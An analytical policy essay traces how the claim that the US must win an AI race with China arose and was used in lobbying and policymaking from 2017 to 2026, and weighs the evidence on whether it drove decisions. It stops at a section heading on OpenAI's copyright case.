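# The US–China "AI race" argument: its origins, its use in lobbying and its effect on policy

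## What the argument says and how its influence can be tested

The "AI race" argument, or race argument for short, is the claim that the United States is in a contest with China over artificial intelligence and must win it, offered as a reason for or against some policy. American politicians and company heads have used it for years. By January 2026 it was so familiar in Congress that Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, worried at a hearing that "we just keep saying it" and asked what the strategies were (Roll Call, *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties*, 2026).

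Members of both parties use the race argument to support policies that have little to do with one another. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, declared an "AI arms race" while his committee worked on a bill to let the president waive certain environmental requirements for mineral refineries. Andy Barr, a Republican from Kentucky, used the argument to call for more coal. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, attacked the Trump administration for letting certain AI chips go to China, in effect accusing the other side of losing the race. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, both said that America had to beat China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper critical of the race framing, sets their remarks beside those of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,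 who asked at the same hearing for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's version of the argument: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" At a conference in September 2025, nearly every speaker agreed that the US must win, but few agreed on how. Axios afterwards called the race "an all-purpose card" that one can play for almost any position (*Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers*, 2025).

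### The premises

Stripped down, the reasoning runs like this:

1. The US and China are in a contest over AI.
2. One side can win it.
3. Losing would do the US grave harm.
4. Policy X decides who wins, or at least shifts the odds.

Therefore the US should adopt X.

Speakers seldom spell out the whole argument. In Washington they argue over X, and rarely over whether there is a contest or whether losing it would be bad. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites experts who think both American camps have the same aim, to contain China. The newspaper has its own reasons for printing that, but the experts have a point about the shared premises. Most of the policy fights are over three ways of filling in X.

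The *speed version* of the race argument opposes regulation on the ground that domestic rules slow American companies and let China overtake them. At the Axios conference, Cruz put beating China ahead of regulating AI safety, a week after he introduced a bill to let AI companies seek temporary relief from rules. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September 2026 that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its edge. In November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "globalist regulation" of AI in any form. Hürriyet Daily News noted in *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) that he had repeatedly warned that international governance could hold the US back against China. The speed version also appears in disputes over *preemption*, meaning a federal law or order that overrides or blocks state laws. AI companies and the White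 House have asked for a single federal standard, arguing that conflicting state rules impede development.

The speed version of the argument holds only if a rule delays American companies long enough to matter, and people who use it almost never say how long the delay would be. That delay would have to be compared with the American lead. A Commerce Department analysis, which Axios cited in *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026), put a leading Chinese model about eight months behind the best American ones. If that is roughly right, a reporting duty that delays an American company by two weeks would not give China the lead, but a two-year moratorium that bound only Americans plausibly would.

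The *denial version* uses the same premises to argue that China must not get advanced chips or *frontier models*, the most capable AI models at a given time. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the Axios conference that selling such chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Among Republicans, the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) has promoted his GAIN AI Act, which would bar exports of advanced AI chips to arms-embargoed countries as long as American buyers still want the chips.

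Denial works mainly through *export controls*, the rules that require a licence to send goods, software or technology abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs them in the US. Chips are easy to control because somebody has to ship them. Models are harder to control because anyone who has a model's *weights*, the numbers it consists of, can run it, and some developers publish them. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former White House technology official, compared using a closed model to going to a restaurant and using an open one, whose weights are published, to getting the recipe. A rival can still acquire some of a closed model's abilities by training its own model on the closed model's answers, a technique known as *distillation*. The law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign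 national inside the US as an export, known as a *deemed export*.

The *export version* recommends the opposite policy. In this version, the US wins if the world, perhaps including China, runs on American technology. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, defined the race as covering the whole "stack" of chips, models and applications, and said "the metric is market share" for winning it, as Axios reported in *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, takes a milder position, that the most advanced chips should stay under export controls but an American stack should spread abroad.

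The denial and export versions of the argument conflict over selling chips to China, and the dispute is basically factual. Amodei objects to Krishnan's position because American chips, even older ones, help Chinese developers improve their models, which then compete for the market share Krishnan wants. Krishnan answers that each sale takes revenue from Huawei, China's main chip designer, and so slows its progress. Both effects could be real, and neither man can determine which is larger, or over how many years, from the premise that America must win.

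People do not always use the race argument to call for going faster. Navrina Singh, whose company Credo AI sells tools for AI governance, told the same conference that America would lose if businesses and consumers did not trust its safety framework. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that a safety protocol with China was possible only because the US held the lead. Amodei wants as large a lead as possible so that American companies can slow down. His position leaves open how large a lead would be enough. Zilan Qian put that question to people in Washington for *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, and nobody had a clear answer. Without one, "get ahead first" can be used to postpone a rule indefinitely, however large the lead.

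### What there is to win

Qian's question is hard because "winning" has at least two meanings, and the premises are much stronger on one of them.

In the dramatic sense, the race is to build AGI, or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Definitions vary, and some people think that a form of it already exists. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the assumptions behind the case for such a race before arguing against it. Proponents assume that AGI is feasible soon, and that a country which controls it while its rivals do not gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals lastingly. They also assume that a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage, and that somebody else is racing or soon will be. If all this is true, it follows that a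 country should avoid slowing its own developers and should slow its rivals'. The same assumptions therefore support both the speed version and the denial version of the argument, which explains why many people see no conflict in holding both.

The whole argument depends on the winner gaining a decisive advantage. That advantage would give the race an end point and make coming second catastrophic. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write in a footnote that a race needs a defined goal state and that "there is no GDP race". If AI brings large but ordinary benefits, a country that falls behind can catch up later, and the winner cannot dominate the others in the meantime.

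The other meaning is ordinary competition, economic or military. *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, published by AI Frontiers, compares the economic form to securing oil rather than building nuclear weapons. Krishnan's market share fits this meaning. A country can gain five points of market share one year and lose them the next, and the contest never ends. Market share is also hard to measure. Krishnan suggested tracking how much text people process with each country's models, which outsiders can hardly do for Chinese systems. Who is ahead also depends on which meaning is used. Kyle Chan, a China scholar at Brookings, told a House committee in April 2026 that the US would hold the decisive advantage if everything came down to computing power and the race to AGI, but he argued that other things matter too.

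The two meanings are easy to confuse. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan called it "imperative" to win the race, on the grounds that the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and bring economic and military benefits. These are benefits of ordinary competition, but the plan pursues them with an urgency that suits a contest somebody wins once and for all.

Critics sometimes overstate the separation, though. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the case for cutting off China's supply of chips starts to break down once AGI is no longer the goal. The case is weaker without that goal, but part of it remains, because a government may want to keep good chips from a rival's army for the same reasons it withholds jet engines.

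Specialists doubt the decisive advantage too. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligent AI, and others who expect espionage to erase any lead. Scholars also dispute whether China is racing to build AGI at all. But refuting the race argument does not show that it has no influence, because governments can act on false premises. Rendall and colleagues themselves warn that unfounded fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

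### Driving a decision or justifying it

Suppose an official signs a rule and says that competition with China left her no choice. Whether she believes this, whether it is correct and whether it affected the rule are three separate questions. People who write about the race argument tend to conflate them, usually by showing that a speaker stands to profit and treating that as an answer to all three. But a speaker's sincerity doesn't determine whether the argument influences policy, since a lobbyist can change a vote with an argument he doesn't believe.

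The race argument *drives* a decision if, without it, the people deciding would have chosen differently, later or in a weaker form. It merely *justifies* the decision if they would have done the same thing and given other reasons. Observers disagree about which is more common. Edelman thinks that in the US the race is mostly a rationalization after the fact and does not motivate most policy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* blames the arms-race framing for deregulation at home. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer of an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

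Edelman and Samm Sacks can both be right, because a White House that wants looser rules for its own reasons may still need the China argument to win the last votes. The question is therefore whom the argument influenced. All three are also giving impressions, and nobody can rerun a decision without the argument, which leaves four kinds of indirect evidence.

Timing is one test of the argument's influence, because an argument that first appears after a decision cannot have caused it. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, the same day that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, later said that R1 proved the revocation right. Even if it did, R1 can hardly have been the reason for the revocation. An older worry about China could have been, so the test has to date the argument itself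 and not just its latest illustration. An argument made before a decision did not necessarily cause it either. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called for "as large of a lead as possible" over China on 16 September 2022, and the government issued sweeping chip controls on 7 October. But The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reports that a filing by the chipmaker Nvidia had given a first sign of the policy weeks before the speech. Sullivan was probably announcing a decision that his colleagues had largely made.

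**Private records.** People choose public reasons to suit their audience, so the race argument's appearance where they expected no audience is stronger evidence that it influenced them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that Biden's senior officials were "unusually blunt in private" that every move served to keep China from winning. This is useful testimony, but the officials were speaking to reporters on background, which officials do to shape coverage. Later recollection is weaker still. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), Sullivan says he took office on the premise that China was determined to surpass the United States. He may well have, but he was speaking five years later and defending his record. Drafts, e-mails and minutes from before a decision would be better evidence than either.

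If the argument stays the same while outcomes differ, something else must explain the difference. Biden's and Trump's officials both spoke of a race with China, but Biden's tightened chip controls and Trump's loosened them. The argument may still have influenced both policies, since something can be necessary for both without explaining why they differ. However, Biden's officials held the denial version of the argument, while several of Trump's hold the export version. If those count as two arguments, then the argument changed along with the policy, and the reason officials switched still has to be explained.

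Money, ideology, trade bargaining or a specific security finding may explain an outcome as well as the race argument does. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive. Meeks has accused the administration of using export controls as "a bargaining chip in tariff negotiations". A legislator who dislikes all regulation would dislike AI rules even without a Chinese rival. Security findings are the hardest to separate from the race argument. In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. The loophole is a narrower reason than the race, but the rentals only look like a loophole to someone who already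 wants to keep the chips from China.

To see how the tests work together, suppose a governor vetoes a bill that would make AI data centres publish their water use, and writes in June that such rules would let China overtake the United States. She had promised the veto to a data-centre company in March, two months before she first mentioned China in a speech. Her office's e-mails discuss 900 jobs at a planned site and mention China only in drafts of the press release. In the same session she signed a bill on AI in hiring, although lobbyists had used the same argument about China against it. The company's threat to build in the next state explains the veto, and she could sign the hiring bill because it put no site at risk. By every test, the race argument had no effect on her decisions.

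The legislature then tries to override the governor's veto and falls two votes short, because three members who had backed the bill change sides. None of them has a data centre coming to their district, money from the company or a record of opposing regulation. All three had attended a briefing on China the week before, and they wrote to colleagues that night that it had changed their minds. Supporters who missed the briefing voted to override. So the race argument kept the bill from becoming law, though it played no part in the governor's veto.

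## How the argument began: 2017 to 2022

The United States had already been in a computing race with Japan in the 1980s. Historians have since interviewed the officials who ran the American side and read many of their papers, so the officials' use of the foreign threat is better documented than most decisions about China.

### The Japanese precedent

In 1981 Japan announced a national project to build a "fifth generation" of computers that could reason. Two years later DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started its own attempt at machine intelligence, the Strategic Computing Initiative. DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on the programme over the following decade. Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002) is a history of the programme based on interviews and documents, many of them kept by former staff.

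Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, and Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, gave Congress three reasons to fund the programme: military applications, a stronger technology base and competition from Japan. The argument about Japan was the most effective in Congress, although the two men had the least faith in it. Much of the alarm there came from Edward Feigenbaum, an American computer scientist who had visited Japan and co-written a book warning that the Japanese were about to dominate AI. Other computer scientists called him "chicken little", but members of Congress believed him. He recommended DARPA, whose computing office had funded his research for years, to them as one of the institutions that could respond.

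Cooper and Kahn went to Japan and came back convinced that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong path. Cooper cited the Japanese threat anyway. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later admitted, adding that he had made the trip specifically to gather material for the argument. DARPA gave a different reason in writing. The executive summary of its plan for the programme, *Strategic Computing* (1983), opens with "certain critical problems in defense".

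The Japanese threat helped the programme in Congress, but there is little sign that it gave DARPA the idea. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, complained to Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to Japan. He recommended spending substantially more than the $50 million Cooper wanted for the first year, which suggests that the argument had probably persuaded someone on the committee's staff. It also helped that Cooper had sounded out the Pentagon in 1981 and 1982, that Reagan was expanding the defence budget, and that Congress trusted DARPA's record. Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme won its funding because different groups saw different things in it.

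The same fear led Congress to loosen antitrust law. American chip and computer companies had begun to pool their research, and the largest of these ventures, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, started in January 1983. In 1984 Congress cut the antitrust liability of joint research ventures to a third of the normal level.

Neither the United States nor Japan built the reasoning machines it wanted. DARPA dropped machine intelligence as a goal, kept the parts of the programme that worked and renamed the effort "high performance computing". The Japanese project had been open to foreigners and had planned no commercial products. It ended in the 1990s, having produced specialised computers that few people used, and most people who remember it call it a failure.

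Cooper did not believe the argument and the threat was small, but the argument probably still won votes. The episode shows that a foreign programme can influence Congress even when it poses little danger. Later warnings about China were not necessarily as hollow, because Japan was an ally with one research project, whereas China is a military rival with a large AI industry.

### A plan with dates in it

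China's cabinet, the State Council, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. Within two weeks, a group of China specialists had translated it into English as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The plan's three deadlines made it easy to quote. Eric Schmidt was then executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and head of a board that advised the Pentagon on innovation. On 1 November, he gave a much blunter version of the deadlines at a conference on AI and security in Washington.

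| Year | Goal in the Chinese plan | Planned size of China's core AI industry | Schmidt's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Overall technology and applications "in step with globally advanced levels" | over 150 billion yuan | "they will have caught up" |
| 2025 | Some technologies and applications at a world-leading level | over 400 billion yuan | "they will be better than us" |
| 2030 | Theories, technologies and applications at world-leading levels; China the "primary AI innovation center" | over 1 trillion yuan | "they will dominate the industries of AI" |

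Schmidt's line for 2020 is a fair paraphrase. For 2025 he dropped the word "some", and for 2030 he changed leading to dominating. He also presented goals as forecasts. Governments often miss their targets, and anyone who heard only Schmidt would not have known that these were targets set by officials with an interest in sounding ambitious.

He didn't invent the rivalry, though. The State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition". It wanted China to gain a "first-mover advantage" and to use AI to strengthen national defence. Its reason for hurrying was that the major developed countries were already treating AI as a matter of competitiveness and national security, though the plan's opening sections name no rival country. Americans would soon give much the same reason for hurrying, citing China.

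Much of the plan is about problems at home, such as an ageing population, pollution, medical care and what the State Council called "social stability". It also lists what China lacked, including high-end chips, core algorithms and enough top researchers. By 2025 China was to have a first set of AI laws, ethical norms and ways to assess the safety of AI systems. This is hard to reconcile with the speed version of the race argument, in which only Americans would face regulation.

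The goal for 2030 is to lead an industry and a field of research. Pursuing it is ordinary competition rather than a contest for final victory, although a country that met the goal would also gain military benefits.

People who knew China well read the plan calmly. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017) places it within a worldwide enthusiasm for AI and notes a good deal of showmanship, including advertisements in the Shanghai metro for English lessons with an AI teacher. Others were more excited. Transformer cites a sponsored article in The Atlantic in which the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the contest to the space race. The response to the Chinese plan was therefore commercial almost from the start.

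Schmidt wanted the US to have a national strategy for AI and spend more on research. He also complained that immigration rules kept out some of the best computer scientists. None of this would obviously have helped Google more than its rivals, and someone with no stake in the company could have asked for all of it.

### Altman's sales pitch

In 2017 OpenAI was still a small non-profit laboratory. The New Yorker reported in 2026 that from that year Sam Altman, one of its co-founders, repeatedly warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money so that OpenAI could keep up. When the officials asked for his source, he answered "I've heard things", according to Futurism's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched "Insane" Plan*, which summarised the magazine's findings. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting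 To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme. One official who looked into it concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

The official is anonymous and was speaking years later, for an article hostile to Altman. He may also have been wrong about Altman's motive, since Altman may have been repeating a rumour he believed. But Altman's claim of a secret crash programme went far beyond the State Council's plan, which concerned industries and research institutes.

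Altman was asking his listeners for money at these private meetings, so he had as much reason to impress them as he would have had at a public hearing. The fact that he spoke privately is therefore weak evidence of what he believed.

The New Yorker also reported that OpenAI's leaders had discussed playing countries off against one another. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, reportedly suggested that world powers, including China and Russia, might bid for the company's technology. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, described the idea as "a prisoner's dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding". Each government would pay because it feared the others would. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*, OpenAI called this account "ridiculous" and said people had only discussed, at a high level, how to encourage cooperation between nations.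 Former employees say the company dropped the plan after staff talked of quitting.

If Altman's pitch was meant to bring in billions of public dollars, it failed, and the money came from Microsoft and other investors instead. The officials could check his claim against intelligence, which may be why his argument persuaded them less than Feigenbaum's had persuaded Congress.

### Facebook finds a use for it

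The first academic criticism came in February 2018, when Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge presented *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, a paper on the dangers of describing AI development as a race. They accepted that China had announced ambitious goals and that companies were competing hard for researchers. But they worried that talk of a race could do harm even if nobody was seriously racing, because people who think they are in a race cut corners on safety and have less patience for public debate. An actual race would also risk conflict between states, and its winner might have far too much power.

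Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument gives speakers a reason to choose their words carefully, but it won't persuade anyone who is sure that China is already racing, because that person can accept all these dangers and reply that losing would be worse. The argument is therefore best suited to 2018, when it was still unclear how far either government would go, and calling AI development a race could help make it one.

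Two months later Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified at a Senate hearing about the company's failure to protect Americans' data. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Zuckerberg told the senators that Chinese internet companies were "a real strategic and competitive threat". On facial recognition, he said that American companies had to be able to innovate or "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". In the same answer he accepted some regulation, saying that companies should obtain special consent for sensitive features of this kind.

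An Associated Press photographer took a picture of Mark Zuckerberg's notes, which included an answer in case a senator asked about splitting up Facebook: "break up strengthens Chinese companies". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, quotes the notes in *US-China AI Race* (2023), its catalogue of uses of the race argument. The notes show that Facebook had prepared the argument as a defence against antitrust action. They don't show whether Zuckerberg believed it, because they were a script for a public appearance.

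The best-known book on the AI race, *AI Superpowers*, came out in September 2018. Its author, Kai-Fu Lee, had run Google in China and then founded a venture capital firm that invests in Chinese start-ups. Lee thought that the big discoveries in AI had mostly been made, and that the advantage would now pass to whoever applied them best. He thought this favoured China, which had abundant data, ruthless entrepreneurs and a government eager to help. He attributed Beijing's interest in AI to a "Sputnik moment" in May 2017, when a program by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, beat the world's best Go player. If he was right, the Chinese plan that alarmed Americans was partly a response to an American company's achievement.

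Lee's thesis was useful to opponents of privacy law. He had said elsewhere that Chinese users were more willing to give up some privacy for convenience. The AI Now Institute disputes this, pointing to Chinese consumers and workers who have protested against facial recognition in public places and housing estates. Lee's investments gave him a reason to talk up Chinese companies, but he also knew them far better than most of his American readers.

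That November, Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding responded to talk of a race in *Beyond the AI Arms Race*, an essay in Foreign Affairs. They noted that a Google search for "AI arms race" gave fewer than 300 results before 2016 and more than 50,000 by the time they wrote, though this is a crude measure that also counts critics' articles. They objected above all to the idea that whatever China gains in AI, America loses. American companies ran research laboratories in China, Chinese researchers worked in American ones, and much of what either side discovered was useful to both. Policies that cut these ties would therefore deprive the US of some of the talent it was relying on to win.

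Their description was accurate in 2018. It is a weaker reply to the denial version of the argument, because a government can benefit from an exchange overall and still want to stop the part that helps a rival's army.

### The commission

Congress had meanwhile created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the defence bill of August 2018. The commission worked from 2019 to 2021, with Schmidt as chairman and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, as vice-chairman. Its members included Safra Catz, chief executive of Oracle; Andy Jassy, who then ran Amazon's cloud business; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; and Andrew Moore of Google's cloud division. All four companies sold computing services to the government or wanted to. Other members came from universities, government laboratories and the intelligence world.

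In its final report, published in March 2021, the commission warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It recommended:

- more federal money for AI research;
- a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI;
- closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial suppliers of AI;
- tighter export controls on the equipment that makes chips.

The second and third items would clearly benefit companies whose executives sat on the commission. More research money would help those companies less directly, and the export controls would mostly cost American businesses sales. The interests of the members' employers therefore don't explain the whole list.

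The commission also called the industry's concentration a threat to American competitiveness, because a few companies were hiring researchers away from everyone else and only they could pay for the computers that large models need. Facebook's position in Zuckerberg's notes was the opposite, that America needed big companies to beat China.

The AI Now Institute argues that little came of this criticism. Its example is the National AI Research Resource, a plan to give researchers across the country access to computing power and data. The plan's designers cited the commission's report and proposed public-private partnerships instead of government-owned computers, so the government would probably have rented the machines from the same few companies. The concern about dependence on those companies is a good one, but free computing time would still help a researcher at a small college.

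The commission's effect on spending is harder to trace than its effect on personnel. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer, but the Pentagon had been asking the technology industry for help since at least 2019. Jason Matheny, one of the commissioners, moved to the White House, where he was among the officials whose work led to the chip controls of October 2022.

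When the commission closed in October 2021, Schmidt and its executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, started the privately funded Special Competitive Studies Project to pursue the same aims. Schmidt had left Alphabet's board by then, so his persistence suggests that he believed what he was saying, although he still had a fortune invested in technology. His new organisation warned that the US was "perilously and unwittingly close to ceding" its lead and recommended "non-regulatory approaches to governance" for AI, without making clear what those would be.

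### Against antitrust and privacy bills

In these years the large technology companies worried less about AI policy than about being broken up, which some politicians were calling for. In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, replied that people were also concerned about the power of Chinese companies, and that those companies would not be broken up. In June 2021 members of the House introduced a group of antitrust bills aimed at the biggest platforms. That September the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a paper on the "national security issues" in the bills.

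Some of the association's objections were specific. One bill would have required platforms to share data with competitors and make their services work with competitors' services, and the association warned that foreign companies could get hold of the data. Drafters could address that by excluding foreign companies. Another bill would have restricted acquisitions by American platforms but not by their foreign rivals. That difference matters only if American companies stay ahead through acquisitions, and supporters of the bill thought the platforms bought start-ups to get rid of competitors.

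Twelve former national security officials followed with a similar letter. Politico later found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to the big technology companies. Those ties are a good reason to give the letter less weight as independent testimony, but they don't show that its arguments are wrong.

The Biden administration had already rejected the industry's reasoning on antitrust. In his July 2021 executive order on competition, the president wrote that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home and abroad, rather than "the tolerance of domestic monopolization". His officials took the contest with China very seriously but drew the opposite conclusion from the industry's about antitrust.

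From late 2020 the Chinese authorities cracked down on Alibaba, Tencent and other large companies, so Sandberg's contrast between American scrutiny and Chinese indulgence soon looked out of date. Some observers think Beijing used the threat of antitrust penalties to bring these companies into line with its industrial policy. If so, the campaign was not a model for American regulators, but it still slowed the companies that were supposed to be racing ahead unhindered.

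Opponents of privacy law also used the argument. A vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce objected to the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a 2022 federal bill, arguing that the country was "in a global race with China to lead the world in AI". China had by then passed a national data protection law, while Congress still had not. Enforcement in China is less certain, particularly against the state, but Chinese companies were subject to rules.

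None of these bills became law. The AI Now Institute shows convincingly that lobbyists used the race argument against them, but this doesn't prove that the argument stopped them. The platforms also spent heavily on ordinary lobbying, and the privacy bill ran into trouble partly because Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House and a Californian, objected that it would override her state's stricter law. Showing that the race argument was decisive would require finding members of Congress who changed sides because of it, and the catalogue doesn't name any.

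### A response or an invention

There are two common accounts of how the argument began. One is that Americans were reacting to a plan the Chinese government had published. DigiChina recalls that "governments and markets worldwide took notice" when the plan appeared. The other is that technology companies and the defence establishment built up the threat because doing so served their interests. The AI Now Institute comes close to saying this.

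The dates support the first account as an explanation of the fear itself. Schmidt gave his speech less than four months after the State Council released the plan, and he took his deadlines from it. Talk of an arms race also increased greatly in the same period. But the plan can't have been the whole cause. Beijing had issued an AI plan in May 2016, the *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* (translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre), and it caused little alarm in Washington. Americans had also noticed China's progress before July 2017. A White House research strategy of October 2016 showed that Chinese authors were publishing more papers than American authors on deep learning, the method behind most modern AI.

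The speed version, by contrast, followed events in Washington in each case. Zuckerberg spoke of Chinese competitors nine months after the State Council's plan appeared but only weeks after the Cambridge Analytica story broke. The industry association published its paper three months after the House bills, and the Chamber of Commerce made the argument when it was opposing a privacy bill. Nothing in the plan implied that Facebook should not be broken up or that Americans should have weaker privacy rights. The companies applied an existing fear to whatever threatened them at the time.

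Altman's "Manhattan Project" claim fits neither account well. Nobody has reported in which month of 2017 he first made it, so the plan may have prompted it, but can't have been his evidence for it.

The version of the argument that called for denying China technology can more plausibly be described as a response to China's actual position. The State Council had listed high-end chips among the country's weaknesses, and four years later the commission proposed restricting the machines used to make them. American specialists would have known without the plan that China bought its best chips abroad. Still, a country that wants to lead in AI but cannot make the chips for it is vulnerable to pressure over its chip supply, whether or not anyone in California has a commercial interest in saying so.

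## How companies and lobby groups use it

Before 2023, the companies that warned Congress about China were mostly defending social networks, online shops and search engines. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months senators were discussing rules for AI itself, which gave AI developers their own reason to bring up China. Marc Andreessen, whose investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has stakes in many AI companies, published an essay against safety regulation in 2023. According to Transformer, he wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI" was that China would win global dominance.

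Speakers at Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024 also connected light regulation with American strength. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), which analyses the hearings, calls this "AI nationalism". Industry witnesses linked unrestricted AI development to American values, which Altman did by talking about small businesses. Several senators then took up the idea. The order in which they spoke is weak evidence of who persuaded whom, because politicians had already been hearing about Chinese AI for six years.

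One witness, Rijul Gupta of DeepMedia AI, warned the senators against copying China's rules, which he considered harmful. OpenAI later complained that Chinese developers can use other people's data however they like. Both may be right, because a government can police what chatbots say about politics while ignoring copyright. But Gupta and OpenAI described China in nearly opposite ways and still reached the same conclusion, that the American government should give AI companies more freedom.

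### The 2025 submissions

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. NITRD, a federal office that coordinates computing research, has published 10,068 of the answers. Respondents included AI companies, think tanks, business groups and a publishers' association, according to Just Security.

OpenAI (2025) responded to the White House's request for information on AI policy with fifteen pages, and Anthropic (2025) with ten. *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, summarises Anthropic's requests, which included new power capacity equal to about 4% of the American grid's. Silicon Republic's *US AI Action Plan* (2025) reports Google's requests on copyright and privacy. Meta made its case to the public that year through the American Edge Project, an advocacy group it funds, and Nvidia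 attacked export controls in its public statements.

| Company | What it asked for | How it brought in the contest | What it stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Relief from state AI laws; use of copyrighted works for training; wider exports to friendly countries and strict controls on China; faster building permits; more federal use of AI | A Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" | Less legal risk, cheaper data and power, new customers |
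| Anthropic | Government testing of models; tighter chip controls; security standards for AI laboratories; 50 gigawatts of power; more federal use of AI | America's "dominance and leadership" | Power, government customers and weaker Chinese rivals |
| Google | Copyright and privacy rules that leave room for training | A "global AI competition" that policy will decide | Cheaper data and fewer limits on using it |
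| Meta, through American Edge | No "patchwork" of state AI laws | State laws would let China "surge ahead" | Fewer state rules to follow |
| Nvidia | Looser export controls | America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world" | Chip sales abroad |

OpenAI made all three versions of the race argument in one document, describing the aim of the export version as "winning diffusion". The three positions conflict little for OpenAI because it sells access to models. Keeping chips from China does not reduce its sales, and every country that adopts American AI is a possible customer. OpenAI also proposed that the government compare two figures used in business plans, the "total addressable market" (the whole world except China and its few allies) and the part of that market that would prefer "democratic rails".

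The words China, Chinese, PRC and CCP occur 36 times in OpenAI's text, or 33 times if "CCP-led China" and two similar phrases count once each. Transformer is right that OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it for every proposal. But the mentions are spread unevenly. Nineteen are in the first five pages, where OpenAI introduces its requests, and ten more are in the section on export controls, where China is the subject anyway. The detailed section on state laws has one, and the section on government use of AI has none. In that last section, OpenAI complains that approving cloud software for federal use takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three in the private sector, which is a reasonable complaint whether or not the US is competing with China.

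OpenAI counted 781 proposed state bills and argued that states can enforce such laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. It proposed a voluntary partnership with the government in which companies would share what they knew about risks and get protection from state rules on the most capable models. It cited California's SB 1047 as an example of such a rule. Opponents of that safety-testing bill had said in 2024 that it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI did not estimate how much time it would lose to any of the 781 bills.

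Anthropic relied mainly on the denial version of the argument. Its top requests concerned chip controls and the testing of models for national security risks, according to *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* (Jones, 2025). The urgency came from Anthropic's forecast that "powerful AI", able to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, would arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. On that timeline, chip controls would be very valuable even if they held China back for only two years. If progress is slower, there is more reason to worry that China will use the time to build its own chips.

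Nvidia wanted the opposite policy on chips, also on the grounds that it would help America win. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) notes that Jensen Huang, the chief executive who had lobbied for that policy, resigned in November 2026. Nvidia will still have an interest in selling chips after his departure.

### OpenAI's case on copyright

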